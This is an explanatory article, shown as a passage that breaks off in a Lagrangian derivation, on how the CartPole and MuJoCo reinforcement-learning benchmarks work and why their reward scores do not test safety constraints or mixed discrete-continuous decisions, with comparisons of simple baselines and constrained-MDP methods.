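# Why CartPole and MuJoCo benchmarks do not test safety constraints or mixed discrete-continuous decisions in reinforcement learning

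## What are CartPole and the MuJoCo tasks, and what does a score on them measure?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns to make a sequence of decisions by trial and error. Researchers usually test a new algorithm first on a few small simulated control problems. The best known is CartPole, in which the program balances a pole on a moving cart. Most of the others involve making a robot walk or run in a simulation built with MuJoCo, a physics engine. An algorithm's score on each problem is the total reward it collects. What goes into that total determines whether it is any guide to safety or to the kind of decision a power-grid operator makes.

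### Agents, rewards and episodes

The learner is the agent, and whatever it acts on is the environment. At each time step the environment is in some state. The agent receives an observation of that state, chooses an action, and gets back a new observation and a reward, which is a number rating the step. The rule that turns observations into actions is the policy, nowadays usually a neural network. In the notation of Barto, Sutton and Watkins, in *Sequential Decision Problems and Neural Networks*, a policy π assigns to the state x at time t the action a = π(x), and the aim is to find the policy with the largest expected return:

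E[ r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + … ]

Here r₁, r₂ and so on are the successive rewards, and γ is a discount factor, at least 0 and below 1, that makes later rewards count for less. Most experiments divide the agent's experience into episodes, attempts that each begin from a slightly random starting state. In published results, "return" normally means the undiscounted sum of the rewards over one episode, averaged over several episodes.

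A benchmark is a fixed set of environments on which people can run different algorithms and compare returns. CartPole and the MuJoCo tasks usually come from Gym, a toolkit that OpenAI released in 2016, or Gymnasium, its maintained successor from the Farama Foundation. *OpenAI Gym* (Brockman, Cheung and colleagues, 2016) described a single interface for every environment. The user's program passes an action to a function called `step`, which returns an observation, a reward, a flag that marks the end of the episode, and a dictionary called `info` for extra diagnostics. This interface has no dedicated field for a cost signal, which is a number, separate from the reward, that the environment emits when the agent breaks a safety rule. A designer could put one in `info`, but the interface doesn't require it.

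*Gymnasium* (Towers, Kwiatkowski and colleagues, 2024) splits the end-of-episode flag into termination, where the episode ends because of the state the agent has reached, such as a fallen pole, and truncation, where time runs out. The learning algorithm counts all future reward as zero after a termination, but after a truncation it uses an estimate of the reward that would have followed. The paper gives the example of a race over a set number of laps. If crossing the finish line terminates the episode, the agent loses no reward for driving in a way that would make the car crash a moment later. If crossing the line only truncates the episode, the agent learns to drive as though the race continued, a little slower and more safely.

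Termination is the closest thing to a safety rule in the standard tasks, which are the classic control tasks (CartPole, Pendulum, MountainCar, Acrobot) and the MuJoCo locomotion tasks (Hopper, HalfCheetah, Walker2d, Ant, Humanoid).

### CartPole

In CartPole, a cart moves along a frictionless track with a pole attached to it by a free hinge. According to the Farama Foundation's *Cart Pole* page, the agent observes the cart's position and velocity and the pole's angle and angular velocity. Its only two actions are to push the cart left or right with a fixed force. Every step earns a reward of +1, including the last. The episode terminates when the pole leans more than 12 degrees from vertical or the cart's centre moves more than 2.4 units from the middle of the track, and Gymnasium truncates it at 500 steps.

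The return is therefore the number of steps the pole stayed up, to a maximum of 500. *Cart Pole* gives the return that marks success as 475 in its header table and 500 in its running text. The score doesn't measure how close a policy came to failing, so a policy that holds the pole within one degree of vertical and one that lets it swing out to eleven degrees both score 500, as long as neither fails.

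The pole-balancing problem is much older than the toolkit. Barto, Sutton and Anderson (1983), in *Neuronlike adaptive elements that can solve difficult learning control problems*, taught a system of two simple adaptive elements to balance a simulated pole, and Gymnasium's task follows their version. Theirs used a failure signal instead of +1 per step. Anderson (1987), in *Strategy Learning with Multilayer Connectionist Representations*, wrote out the signal as −1 when the pole passes 12 degrees or the cart passes 2.4 metres, and 0 at all other times. The agent could take any path that stayed within these limits, which is close to how an engineer would write a safety rule. Jervis and Fallside (1992), in *Pole Balancing on a Real Rig Using a Reinforcement Learning Controller*, called the signal a cost and described balancing as a by-product of avoiding it.

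The whole task in CartPole is to satisfy a constraint, so one could argue that it is a constraint problem. But the agent gains nothing by going near the boundary, so CartPole cannot show what a learner does when maximizing reward conflicts with obeying a rule.

The version of CartPole that Gymnasium distributes makes only one demand of the agent, but an early variation made two that conflicted. *Training and Tracking in Robotics*, by Selfridge, Sutton and Barto, penalised the agent whenever the pole was within one degree of vertical, at a tenth of the penalty for failure. The share of time the pole spent there fell from 22% to 8%. A larger penalty reduced the share further, but the agent also failed more often at balancing the pole, because the penalty for failure was now relatively smaller. Both demands were combined into a single number, and the agent met one by neglecting the other.

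### HalfCheetah and Humanoid

HalfCheetah is a flat, two-dimensional running robot with nine body parts and eight joints. The Farama Foundation's *Half Cheetah* page specifies an observation of 17 numbers (positions, angles and velocities) and an action of six numbers, each between −1 and 1, which set the torques at six of the joints. With the default weights, the reward at each step is

reward = forward speed − 0.1 × (sum of the squared action values)

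The second term, the "control cost", is at most 0.6 per step, when all six torques are at full strength. Running 0.6 metres per second faster offsets that. The episode never terminates, but Gymnasium truncates it after 1,000 steps, or 50 simulated seconds. The formula does not include posture, so a cheetah that slides along on its back scores the same as one that gallops at the same speed and with the same effort.

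Humanoid is a three-dimensional figure with a torso, two arms and two legs. The Farama Foundation's *Humanoid* page lists 348 observed numbers and 17 torques. Its reward has four terms:

reward = 5 (while healthy) + 1.25 × forward speed − 0.1 × (sum of the squared action values) − 0.0000005 × (squared contact force, with a cap)

"Healthy" means only that the torso's height is between 1.0 and 2.0 metres. If it leaves that range, the episode ends and the agent receives no further reward. The last term, the "contact cost", penalises hard impacts. This penalty is capped, so it stops increasing beyond a certain force.

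Very different behaviours can earn the same Humanoid score. Ignoring the two small penalties, a figure that stands still for all 1,000 steps earns 5,000. One that walks at one metre per second for the whole episode earns 6,250, and so does one that sprints at four metres per second and falls over after 625 steps. The score alone doesn't show whether the robot walked steadily or sprinted and fell, a difference that matters for the safety of anyone standing near it.

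The terms "control cost" and "contact cost" are easy to misread because work on safe reinforcement learning uses "cost" for the separate signal defined earlier. In HalfCheetah and Humanoid, these costs are subtracted when the reward is calculated. The tasks set no limit on them, so an agent can incur more of either whenever the extra reward for speed outweighs it. Gymnasium lists the individual reward terms in `info`, so a researcher could log them, but the learning algorithm ordinarily receives only the total.

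The Farama Foundation's *mo-halfcheetah*, a version of HalfCheetah for research on several objectives at once, returns forward speed and control cost as two separate numbers. Adding them with weights of 1.0 and 0.1 gives the ordinary HalfCheetah reward. The foundation's *mo-humanoid* does the same with weights of 1.25 and 0.1. Although these versions report control cost separately, they set no limit on it, so it is still something to trade against speed.

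The contact cost seems to have mattered little as a safeguard. A bug in version 4 of Humanoid kept it at zero, so agents trained on that version received no penalty for impact. The Farama Foundation restored the cost in version 5.

| Task | Observation | Action | Reward per step | Termination | Separate cost signal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pole balancing as in Anderson | 4 numbers | Discrete: left or right | −1 on failure, otherwise 0 | Pole past 12° or cart past 2.4 m | None |
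| CartPole-v1 | 4 numbers | Discrete: left or right | +1 | Pole past 12° or cart past 2.4 | None |
| HalfCheetah-v5 | 17 numbers | Continuous: 6 torques | Speed minus control cost | Never | None |
| Humanoid-v5 | 348 numbers | Continuous: 17 torques | Healthy bonus plus weighted speed, minus control and contact costs | Torso height outside 1.0–2.0 m | None |

### The engine is not the task

MuJoCo, short for Multi-Joint dynamics with Contact, is a general-purpose physics engine, though people often use the name, confusingly, to mean HalfCheetah and related tasks. Google DeepMind's *Overview* says that Roboti first developed the engine, and that DeepMind acquired it in October 2021 and released the source code in May 2022. A user describes bodies, joints and motors in a text file, and the engine computes how they move. Whoever writes the task defines the reward, the observation and the conditions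 for ending an episode.

The constraints in MuJoCo are physical. For example, joints bend only so far, tendons have limited length, and feet do not sink through the floor. The engine's solver computes the forces needed to enforce these limits. A safety constraint, by contrast, is a rule that the agent can break but should not.

The MuJoCo engine can simulate very different tasks. Version 5 of the Gymnasium tasks lets users load other robots. The Farama Foundation's *Gymnasium MuJoCo v5 Environments* demonstrates this with models of real robots such as the four-legged Unitree Go1, for which the user has to lower the "healthy" height range because its body is smaller. Later suites for safe reinforcement learning also run on MuJoCo and add hazards and cost signals. The lack of safety constraints therefore comes from the locomotion tasks rather than the engine.

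### Why these tasks became the standard

CartPole and the MuJoCo tasks take little computation to run. Towers and colleagues found that one step of CartPole takes so little that running many copies in parallel processes is slower than running them one after another, because starting and managing the processes takes longer than simulating the physics. A student with a laptop can test an idea in an afternoon and repeat the run with different random seeds.

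Scores are also comparable across laboratories. Brockman and colleagues promised to give an environment a new version number whenever it changed, so that nobody would compare results from different tasks. For example, a return of 200 is a perfect score on the first version of CartPole, where episodes stop at 200 steps, but a mediocre one on the second. The Farama Foundation warns, however, that one release of Gym slightly altered the Humanoid robot without changing the version number, so results from before and after that release are not comparable. Even so, a shared interface with numbered tasks was a large improvement on every group writing its own simulator. The Farama Foundation estimates that hundreds, if not thousands, of papers use the MuJoCo tasks.

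These benchmarks compare learning algorithms. Brockman and colleagues named two measures: the average return after learning is complete, and the amount of experience the algorithm needs to get there. They emphasized the amount of experience because anyone with enough computing power can raise the final return. They also pointed out that reinforcement learning has no equivalent of the hidden test sets used in other branches of machine learning, so researchers can tune an algorithm to the same tasks on which they report its results. To address this, they proposed that users publish code and a write-up for others to examine.

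A single return is a sensible measure for comparing learning algorithms, which is what the standard tasks were designed for. If one algorithm reaches a return of 6,000 on Humanoid with half the experience another needs, that is useful to know. The tasks were not designed to certify that a trained policy is safe to use, and their inability to do so doesn't make them worse for comparing algorithms. The problem arises when someone treats a high return as evidence of fitness for work in which some outcomes are unacceptable.

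### The claim

Ramanujam, Elyoumi and colleagues (2025) write in *SafeOR-Gym* that CartPole, Pendulum and the MuJoCo locomotion simulations offer "simple dynamics with no explicit safety constraints", and that such environments rarely involve the mixed discrete-continuous decisions of real operational problems. They make this claim in the introduction to justify building a new benchmark of planning and scheduling problems. They therefore had an interest in finding fault with the older tasks, but readers can check much of the claim against the documentation.

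The task specifications support the claim that these benchmarks have no explicit safety constraints. CartPole and Humanoid end the episode after a fall, which acts as an implicit constraint because the agent loses any further reward. Neither has a cost signal or a limit on one. HalfCheetah lacks even the implicit constraint, since a fall does not end its episodes.

A mixed decision combines a discrete choice with a continuous one. For example, a power station operator decides whether a generator runs and, if so, how much power it produces. The standard tasks never require such decisions. Towers and colleagues describe the classic control tasks as having either a discrete or a continuous action space, and the MuJoCo tasks as having only continuous ones. Gymnasium does support mixed actions, since its composite types, `Tuple` and `Dict`, would let a designer combine an on/off switch and a power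 level in one action.

Whether the tasks have "simple dynamics" is harder to settle from their specifications, because a system with many joints and sensors can still be easy to control. CartPole, with four numbers to observe and two possible pushes, is simple by any standard. A MuJoCo body with 17 motors and feet that strike the ground is not obviously simple, and Towers and colleagues present the MuJoCo tasks as the more realistic and high-dimensional end of what Gymnasium offers. The Farama Foundation, however, calls the robot models unrealistic and reports that current algorithms solve even the hardest of the tasks.

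## How hard are these tasks to control?

One way to judge how hard a task is to control is to find the simplest controller that scores well on it. If a controller defined by a few random numbers can balance the pole in CartPole, then an algorithm's success at balancing it is weak evidence that the algorithm could manage anything harder. Researchers have tried very simple controllers on most of the standard tasks, and the results vary considerably by task.

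### Random guessing on the classic control tasks

Oller, Glasmachers and Cuccu (2020), in *Analyzing Reinforcement Learning Benchmarks with Random Weight Guessing*, drew every weight of small neural networks at random from a normal distribution and let each network control the task without any training. The three network designs had no hidden layer (a linear controller), one hidden layer of four units, or two hidden layers of four units each. For each design, they generated 10,000 networks and ran each one for 20 episodes.

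On CartPole-v0, the version that stops at 200 steps, more than 3% of the linear networks averaged above 195, the score that counts as solving the task. At a rate of 3%, finding one that succeeds would take about 33 guesses on average, and 100 guesses would include at least one success with probability 1 − 0.97¹⁰⁰, or about 95%. Testing all 10,000 linear networks took just over three minutes on one machine.

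A linear network for CartPole has eight weights, four for each of the two pushes, and it chooses the push with the larger output. The choice depends only on the difference between the two sets of four, and doubling all the weights doesn't change it. Each network therefore amounts to a direction in four-dimensional space, and with normally distributed weights every direction is equally likely. So the share of random networks that solve the task, more than 3%, is also the share of all linear rules of this kind that solve it.

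This result reflects the difficulty of the task because guessing involves no learning algorithm. When a trained agent scores well, the cause could be the algorithm, careful tuning, or an easy task. With guessing, the only choices are the network design and the distribution of the weights. Oller and colleagues found that the shape of the distribution made almost no difference, though adding constant "bias" inputs to the networks generally lowered their scores. They concluded that CartPole is trivial and probably unsuitable for testing sophisticated algorithms. The share of successful guesses may be lower on CartPole-v1, since a controller that lets the cart drift slowly towards the edge could last 200 steps but not 500.

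The other classic tasks are harder to solve by guessing. In Pendulum, which requires swinging a pendulum up and holding it there, the best guessed network without bias inputs scored −635, while a good score is about −140. In MountainCar, an underpowered car has to rock back and forth to climb out of a valley. The best guess scored −120, just short of the −110 needed to solve the task, and most guesses earned the minimum score. Ramanujam and colleagues describe both CartPole and Pendulum as having simple dynamics, but Pendulum is much harder to solve by guessing.

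### A CartPole controller with six numbers

Engineers can solve CartPole with control theory. Kundu (2026), in *Same Fix, Different Weights*, asked Claude Opus 5.5, a language model made by Anthropic, to write the weights of a CartPole network directly. The prompt contained the task's documentation, its source code, and a network whose 4,610 weights were all zero. Claude had to answer in one reply, without running code or seeing an episode.

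Kundu made three attempts and ran each network for 100 episodes. All three averaged 500, the maximum score. For comparison, Kundu trained a network of the same size with proximal policy optimization (PPO), one of the most widely used learning algorithms. That network averaged 495.3 after 100,000 steps of training, dropped to 275.7 after a million, and reached 500 after five million.

Claude's controller used only six non-zero weights. Four of them compute the sum

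s = 1.0x + 1.7ẋ + 19θ + 3.5θ̇

and the other two carry it through the network to the output. Here x is the cart's position, ẋ its velocity, θ the pole's angle in radians, and θ̇ the pole's angular velocity, with positive values to the right. The controller pushes right when s is positive and left when it is negative.

Suppose the cart is 0.5 units right of centre and moving left at 0.2 units per second. The pole leans 0.05 radians (about 3 degrees) to the right and is swinging back towards vertical at 0.1 radians per second. Then

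s = 1.0(0.5) + 1.7(−0.2) + 19(0.05) + 3.5(−0.1) = 0.50 − 0.34 + 0.95 − 0.35 = 0.76

so the controller pushes right, which moves the cart back under the leaning pole. The size of s doesn't matter, because every push in CartPole has the same force.

When the cart is too far right, the position term makes the controller push right. This tips the pole to the left, and the controller then has to push left to catch it, which brings the cart back towards the centre.

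Claude replied that the four gains matched those of a linear-quadratic regulator, a standard control method for systems whose equations of motion are linear or nearly so. The method finds the linear rule that minimises a weighted sum of squared errors and squared effort.

Kundu points out that Claude was reproducing a known controller, and that the three networks were nearly identical, so they are closer to one success than to three. Claude also had the source code, which contains the equations of motion, while a learning algorithm has to work from experience. These reservations limit what the experiment shows about Claude, but it still shows that a rule with four gains earns a perfect score on CartPole.

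The same approach failed on Acrobot, a hanging two-link arm that must swing its free end above a line using only a motor at the middle joint. Claude derived a plausible rule from the physics, but the two networks it wrote averaged −283.5 and −172.8, well below the −90.8 that PPO reached after 100,000 steps. On the third attempt, Claude reached its output limit before giving an answer. In a second experiment, Kundu let Claude test its network on batches of 32 episodes and revise it. The score rose to −84.8 with five batches and −83.2 with 25, still short of fully trained PPO at −76.4.

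Random guessing does surprisingly well on Acrobot by comparison. In the experiment by Oller and colleagues, one in a thousand linear networks averaged −80.5 or better over its 20 episodes. Good Acrobot controllers can therefore be very simple, even though Claude couldn't derive one from the equations.

MountainCar is difficult in a different way, because it is hard to learn even though it is easy to control. Kundu found that PPO never reached the flag at the top of the hill, even after five million steps of training. Yet a rule that always pushes in the direction the car is already moving reaches the flag and scores −119.5. The task gives the same penalty at every step until the car reaches the flag, so an agent that has never reached it cannot tell which actions were better.

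### Linear policies and random search on the MuJoCo tasks

When deep reinforcement learning first produced running robots in MuJoCo, many researchers credited the neural networks. Rajeswaran, Lowrey and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Generalization and Simplicity in Continuous Control*, tested this by replacing the network with a linear policy, which multiplies the observations by a table of weights and adds a constant to get each torque. For HalfCheetah, with 17 observations and six torques, the table has 102 entries. They also tried a slightly richer policy, which they called RBF. It passes the observations through a fixed layer of random sine waves before the linear step.

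Mania, Guy and Recht (2018), in *Simple random search provides a competitive approach to reinforcement learning*, kept the linear policy and simplified the training as well. Their method begins with a weight table M in which every entry is zero, and repeats these steps:

1. Draw a table δ of random numbers.
2. Run one episode with the weights M + νδ and another with M − νδ, where ν is a small number.
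3. Move M towards whichever version earned the higher return, by an amount proportional to the difference.

In practice, the method averages over many random tables at each update. Mania and colleagues also put the observations on a common scale, adjusted the step size to the spread of the returns, and in some versions ignored the least promising directions.

The table gives returns on version 1 of the Gym tasks. Rajeswaran and colleagues took the neural-network scores from the Gym website. The networks were trained with trust region policy optimization (TRPO), a predecessor of PPO.

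| Task | Linear policy (Rajeswaran and colleagues) | RBF policy (Rajeswaran and colleagues) | Neural network (TRPO) | Linear policy, random search (Mania and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3,651 | 3,810 | 3,668 | 3,909 |
| HalfCheetah | 4,149 | 6,620 | 4,800 | 6,722 |
| Walker2d | 5,234 | 5,867 | 5,594 | 11,389 |
| Ant | 4,607 | 4,816 | 5,007 | 5,146 |
| Humanoid | 6,440 | 6,849 | 6,482 | 11,600 |

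The last column shows random search's best result across three random seeds and every setting that Mania and colleagues tried, so it overstates the method's typical performance. When they fixed the settings and used 100 seeds, the method trained successful policies about 70% of the time on most tasks, but only 20% of the time on Walker2d. Still, the linear policies for Walker2d and Humanoid achieved far higher rewards than any others they had found in the literature.

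Neural networks do have an advantage on HalfCheetah. A linear policy can make the cheetah run, but apparently not as fast as possible. After ten million steps, random search with a linear policy averaged 5,024, while soft actor-critic (SAC), a neural-network method, reached about 11,500. A neural network in *Uncovering Latent Phase Structures and Branching Logic in Locomotion Policies* (2026) averaged 9,668 on the current version of the task.

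Humanoid scores need careful reading because standing still earns about 5,000. Mania and colleagues note that scores of 2,500 or 5,280 had counted as success in earlier papers. Their own method tended to produce robots that stood still for the whole episode, so they removed the bonus for staying upright while training and restored it for evaluation. Some of the resulting humanoids hopped on one leg, walked backwards or moved in a swirl. Mania and colleagues also warn that an algorithm may do well by exploiting quirks of the simulator, and its score would then overstate how well it had learned to walk.

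Raffin, Sigaud and colleagues (2023), in *An Open-Loop Baseline for Reinforcement Learning Locomotion Tasks*, went further and gave the policy no observations. Each joint follows a sine wave with its own amplitude, offset and timing, and all the joints share two frequencies, one for each half of the cycle. With about a dozen adjustable numbers, these oscillators performed about as well as PPO across Ant, HalfCheetah, Hopper, Walker2d and a swimming robot, though not as well as SAC. Raffin and colleagues didn't test Humanoid. The policy couldn't respond to a stumble, but the robots still had some feedback, because a standard low-level controller converted the desired joint positions into torques, and such controllers compare desired positions with actual ones.

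Simple policies remain competitive in newer work. In *Code to Control*, Ahmed, Tenenbaum and colleagues (2026) had a language model write a short program that computes useful quantities from the observations, such as a repeating rhythm for the gait. They then used Mania and colleagues' random search to find a linear map from those quantities to the torques. On six of ten MuJoCo tasks, the resulting controllers outscored a planner that had access to the true simulator. This also suggests that the planner was weak on those tasks, since knowing the exact physics should be an advantage.

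Such simple policies work partly because the tasks begin from a narrow range of states. Rajeswaran and colleagues observed that the walker starts upright and close to its normal walking motion, and that the episode ends if it falls. The policy therefore only has to work near that motion. When they gave a trained walker a small push, it fell and couldn't get up.

They then made harder tasks with the same robots. Some episodes began with the walker lying on the ground, falling no longer ended the episode, and the motors were weaker relative to the body's weight. On the modified walker task, the linear policy learned to get up and move forward, but its gait was less efficient. An RBF policy with 500 sine waves did best, ahead of a neural network. Training from varied starting states also helped the robots withstand pushes. The standard tasks are easy even though the robots are complex enough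 for demanding ones.

### Bang-bang control

The MuJoCo tasks let a policy choose any torque within a range, which seems to require fine judgement about how hard to push. Most learning algorithms use a Gaussian policy, in which the network outputs the centre and spread of a bell curve for each torque and draws the action from it. *Is Bang-Bang Control All You Need?* (Seyde, Gilitschenski and colleagues, 2021) replaced the bell curve with a choice between full force in one direction and full force in the other, which control engineers call bang-bang control.

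Policies that could apply only the two extreme forces performed about as well as Gaussian policies on most tasks in tests with four learning algorithms, including PPO and SAC. The tests used the DeepMind Control Suite, a separate set of tasks that also runs on MuJoCo and includes its own cheetah, walker and humanoid. Many of the Gaussian policies had also learned to use mainly extreme forces, although they could choose anything in between.

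Optimal control theory explains why. Take one motor with force a between −1 and 1, and suppose the state z changes at the rate f(z) + g(z)a, so that the effect of the force is proportional to its size. The controller tries to maximise the total over time of r(z) − c(a), where r is the reward for being in a state and c is the cost of using force. According to Pontryagin's maximum principle, an optimal controller chooses at each moment the force that maximises

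r(z) − c(a) + p·(f(z) + g(z)a)

where p measures how much a small change in the state would add to future reward. Only two parts of this expression depend on a. Writing k for p·g(z), the future reward gained per unit of force, the controller has to maximise ka − c(a). The best force then depends on the form of the cost:

| Cost of force, c(a) | Expression to maximise | Best force |
|---|---|---|
| None | ka | Full force, in the direction given by the sign of k |
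| Proportional to size, \|a\| | ka − \|a\| | Zero if k is between −1 and 1, otherwise full force |
| Proportional to the square, wa² | ka − wa² | k/(2w), up to full force |

Without a penalty, the expression is a straight line in a, so its highest point is at one end of the range. If pushing right helps at all, pushing right as hard as possible helps most. But when k is exactly zero, the choice of force makes no difference at that moment. With a squared penalty, the expression is a curve whose peak can fall anywhere in the range.

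The argument is exact only for continuous time and smooth motion, but it fits the results. Most of the tasks Seyde and colleagues tested had no action cost. One exception was a version of CartPole in which the pole starts hanging down. The two-valued policy swung the pole up and balanced it, but lost reward while balancing because it couldn't use a gentle force.

The Gym tasks fall in between. HalfCheetah and Humanoid subtract 0.1 times the squared action values from the reward, so w is 0.1 and the best torque is 5k, capped at full strength. Partial torque is therefore best only when k is between −0.2 and 0.2. This leaves some room for fine control, but how much depends on the gait. Seyde and colleagues didn't test the Gym versions.

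Raising the action penalty makes the choice of force matter more, but it can also stop an agent from learning. In tasks where reward was rare and the penalty on force was high, the Gaussian policies learned to do almost nothing, because they were penalized long before they found any reward. The two-valued policies couldn't avoid the penalty, so they kept moving and eventually solved the task.

In *Growing Q-Networks*, Seyde, Werner and colleagues (2024) added penalties of 0.1 or 0.5 times the squared action to Control Suite tasks and trained an agent that started with two force levels and gradually moved to nine. It finished with better scores than an agent limited to two levels and explored better than one that had nine from the start. The penalties made its movements noticeably smoother with little loss of the original reward. Constant switching between extremes wears out the motors of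 real machines, but a reward without an action penalty does not discourage it. A task can therefore have a continuous action space but barely test how well an agent chooses the amount of force.

### Why Humanoid is still hard to learn

Making a humanoid walk is a serious problem in robotics, and it is hard to learn even though simple policies can do it. The simplest version of random search by Mania and colleagues never succeeded on Humanoid. Their full version needed about 142,600 episodes to reach a return of 6,000 on Humanoid, compared with about 1,700 to reach the usual target on HalfCheetah. In *Human-Like Goalkeeping in a Realistic Football Simulation* (2025), a training method raised SAC's score on HalfCheetah from 1,401 to 4,552 after 100,000 steps but lowered its score on Humanoid from 2,059 to 605.

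Contact with the ground makes control harder because the forces on the body change abruptly whenever a foot lands. It also affects higher-level control. In *HuGo* (2026), a language model writes code that tells a simulated humanoid where to walk and how to move its hands, while a separate policy controls the joints. Code that looks reasonable can still fail because of contact forces or because the robot doesn't follow its commands exactly.

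"Simple dynamics" is therefore a poor description of Humanoid, whose physics is complicated even though a simple rule is enough to earn a high score. Finding that rule takes many episodes but can take little computing time. Mania and colleagues reached a score of 6,000 in a median of 21 minutes on a machine with 48 processors. Standard algorithms can also learn to control other simulated humanoids. In *Nautilus* (2026), PPO, SAC and a third established method all learned to walk on Loco-MuJoCo, a benchmark that includes humanoid and four-legged robots.

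An industrial plant with operating constraints is also difficult to control because many combinations of actions are not allowed. In Humanoid, any combination of torques is allowed as long as each torque stays within its own range. If a policy outputs a torque outside its range, the program can cut it back to the limit, as Ahmed and colleagues do. The simulator will carry out even a combination that makes the robot fall.

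Suppose three generators must together supply exactly 100 megawatts, and each can produce between 20 and 50. A policy outputs 60, 45 and 10. Moving each number to the nearest permitted value gives 50, 45 and 20. Every generator is now within its range, but the total is 15 megawatts too high, and correcting it means deciding which generators should produce less. If a generator also takes hours to start, the choices available now depend on decisions made earlier in the day.

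## Why is a reward score not enough to judge safety?

Two policies can earn the same return even though only one of them obeys a safety rule. For example, two HalfCheetah policies might use equal effort but run at different speeds. One runs at 3 metres per second for all 1,000 steps, while the other spends 500 steps at 2 metres per second and 500 steps at 4. Both earn 3,000 for speed. If the site has a speed limit of 3.5 metres per second because people work nearby, the first policy never breaks it and the second breaks it on 500 steps. Their returns are still equal because nothing in the task counts steps above a speed limit.

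### Constrained Markov decision processes

The usual way to count such steps is to turn the task into a constrained Markov decision process (CMDP), a model that the mathematician Eitan Altman set out in a 1999 book. An ordinary Markov decision process (MDP) is the standard reinforcement-learning problem, in which the probabilities of moving to each next state depend only on the present state and action. A CMDP adds a cost function c, which assigns a number to each state and action, and a cost limit d. The problem is to find the policy π that

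maximises J_r(π) subject to J_c(π) ≤ d

where J_r(π) is the expected total reward and J_c(π) the expected total cost. A policy that keeps within the limit is called feasible. A CMDP can also have several cost functions, each with its own limit, and a feasible policy has to meet them all.

*Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Ray, Achiam and Amodei, 2019) ranks any agent that breaks the cost limit below every agent that keeps it, whatever their returns. In its environments, the cost is normally 1 on a step where the agent does something unsafe and 0 otherwise, so the total cost is the number of unsafe steps.

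Papers often define the total cost with a discount factor but report it without one. *CRAX* (Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues, 2026) does this, and defines a policy as safe when its undiscounted cost per episode is below 25. The two totals can differ greatly, because with a discount factor of 0.99, a violation at step 500 adds less than 1% as much to the discounted total as a violation at the start.

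### Termination as an implicit safety rule

In CartPole and Humanoid, a fall ends the episode, so the agent earns no further reward. This is a reasonable model of a fall that would end the job in real life.

A fall ends the episode, so the only penalty is the loss of the reward the robot would have earned in the remaining steps. A Humanoid walking at one metre per second earns about 6.25 per step, so its return drops by about 5,600 if it falls at step 100 but only about 60 if it falls at step 990. The later fall is just as harmful to the robot and to anyone underneath it. The designer cannot set the penalty for a fall separately from the rewards for speed and for staying upright, so a Humanoid that sprints and falls can earn the same return as one that walks.

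Ending an episode when the agent fails can even encourage failure. Roy, Girgis and colleagues (2021) point out in *Direct Behavior Specification via Constrained Reinforcement Learning* that an agent earning bonuses at every step has a reason to prolong the episode, while an agent receiving penalties has a reason to end it as soon as possible. Humanoid's bonus of 5 per step gives the agent a reason to stay upright. In a task where most steps had a negative reward, falling over early would be a good strategy.

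Termination also misses many safety problems because it can happen only once per episode. An agent loses no reward if its pole nearly falls 50 times and recovers. A robot that sinks to its knees triggers the same termination as one that lands on its head. Agents can also break many rules repeatedly while continuing their task. Tomilin and colleagues' benchmark, which uses several of the standard MuJoCo bodies, assigns a cost when a robot exceeds a speed limit, rises above a set height, puts a forbidden limb on the ground, leaves a permitted area or enters a hazard. None of these violations has to end the episode. Ending it at the first violation would also treat briefly speeding as seriously as a collision.

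### Two policies and one limit

Suppose the designers of a warehouse robot must choose between two policies. In an average shift, policy A delivers 100 parcels and has 50 incidents of driving too fast near people, while policy B delivers 60 parcels and has 10 incidents. The site allows up to 25 incidents per shift. In reinforcement learning terms, a shift is an episode, the number of parcels delivered is the return, and the number of incidents is the cost.

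Ranked by return, A wins. Under the limit A is not feasible, while B is feasible but leaves 15 units of its allowance unused. The operator can do better than B by choosing a policy at random before each shift. If the operator picks A with probability p, then

expected cost = 50p + 10(1 − p) = 10 + 40p

expected return = 100p + 60(1 − p) = 60 + 40p

The cost reaches 25 when p = 15/40 = 0.375, and the return is then 75, the highest possible within the limit. A reported return above 75 would therefore be a sign that a policy had broken the limit. Researchers have measured such violations, with returns above the feasible maximum, on some planning problems.

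This mixture is safe only on average. On 37.5% of shifts, the robot runs policy A and causes about 50 incidents, twice the limit. Having fewer incidents on other shifts does not make these shifts safer for the people working them.

Other CMDPs can also require randomness. Szepesvári (2020), in *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis*, explains that an ordinary MDP with finitely many states and actions always has an optimal policy that is deterministic, meaning it always takes the same action in a given state. A CMDP may have no deterministic optimal policy, although with n constraints there is always an optimal policy that randomises in at most n states. Szepesvári also notes that randomness is hard to defend in applications such as autonomous driving, where people expect an explanation of why the system acted as it did. But ruling out randomness makes the problem harder to solve, because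 checking whether any deterministic policy meets the constraints is NP-hard, and nobody knows a polynomial-time algorithm for any NP-hard problem.

Suppose the designers have no cost limit and instead subtract a fixed penalty w from the reward for each incident. The learner picks whichever policy scores highest.

| Penalty weight w | A: 100 − 50w | B: 60 − 10w | Mixture: 75 − 25w | What the learner picks |
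|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 75 | 55 | 62.5 | A, which breaks the limit |
| 1 | 50 | 50 | 50 | Anything, since all three tie |
| 2 | 0 | 40 | 25 | B, which delivers 15 fewer parcels than the mixture |

The scores of A and B are equal when 100 − 50w = 60 − 10w, which gives w = 1. A scores higher at any lower weight, and B at any higher one. At exactly 1, the mixture and A are both among the best choices. If the designers published only the penalised score of 50, readers could not tell whether the policy had 50 incidents or 10.

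A wider choice of policies doesn't necessarily help. *Position* (Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien, 2025) gives an example with a continuous range of options. The task is to choose x between 0 and π/2 to minimise cos x while keeping sin x at or below a limit ε, which lies between 0 and 1. The answer is x = arcsin ε. With a fixed penalty weight c, the task becomes to minimise cos x + c sin x. For any c below 1, the minimum is at π/2, which breaks the limit. For any c above 1, it is at 0, which satisfies the limit but has the worst possible objective. At c = 1 the two ends tie, and every point between them is worse. So no value of c gives the right answer, even as a tie.

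### Deriving the Lagrangian method

The Lagrangian method keeps the penalty but adjusts its weight during training. Write λ for the adjustable weight, and apply it to the cost in excess of the limit:

L(π, λ) = return(π) − λ × (cost(π) − 25)

The method follows from this expression in four steps.

1. Fix a policy and look for the λ, zero or above, that makes L as small as possible. If the policy is over the limit, the bracket is positive and L falls without end as λ grows. If the policy is within the limit, the smallest value of L is the return itself, at λ = 0. The policy whose smallest L is highest is therefore the best feasible policy.
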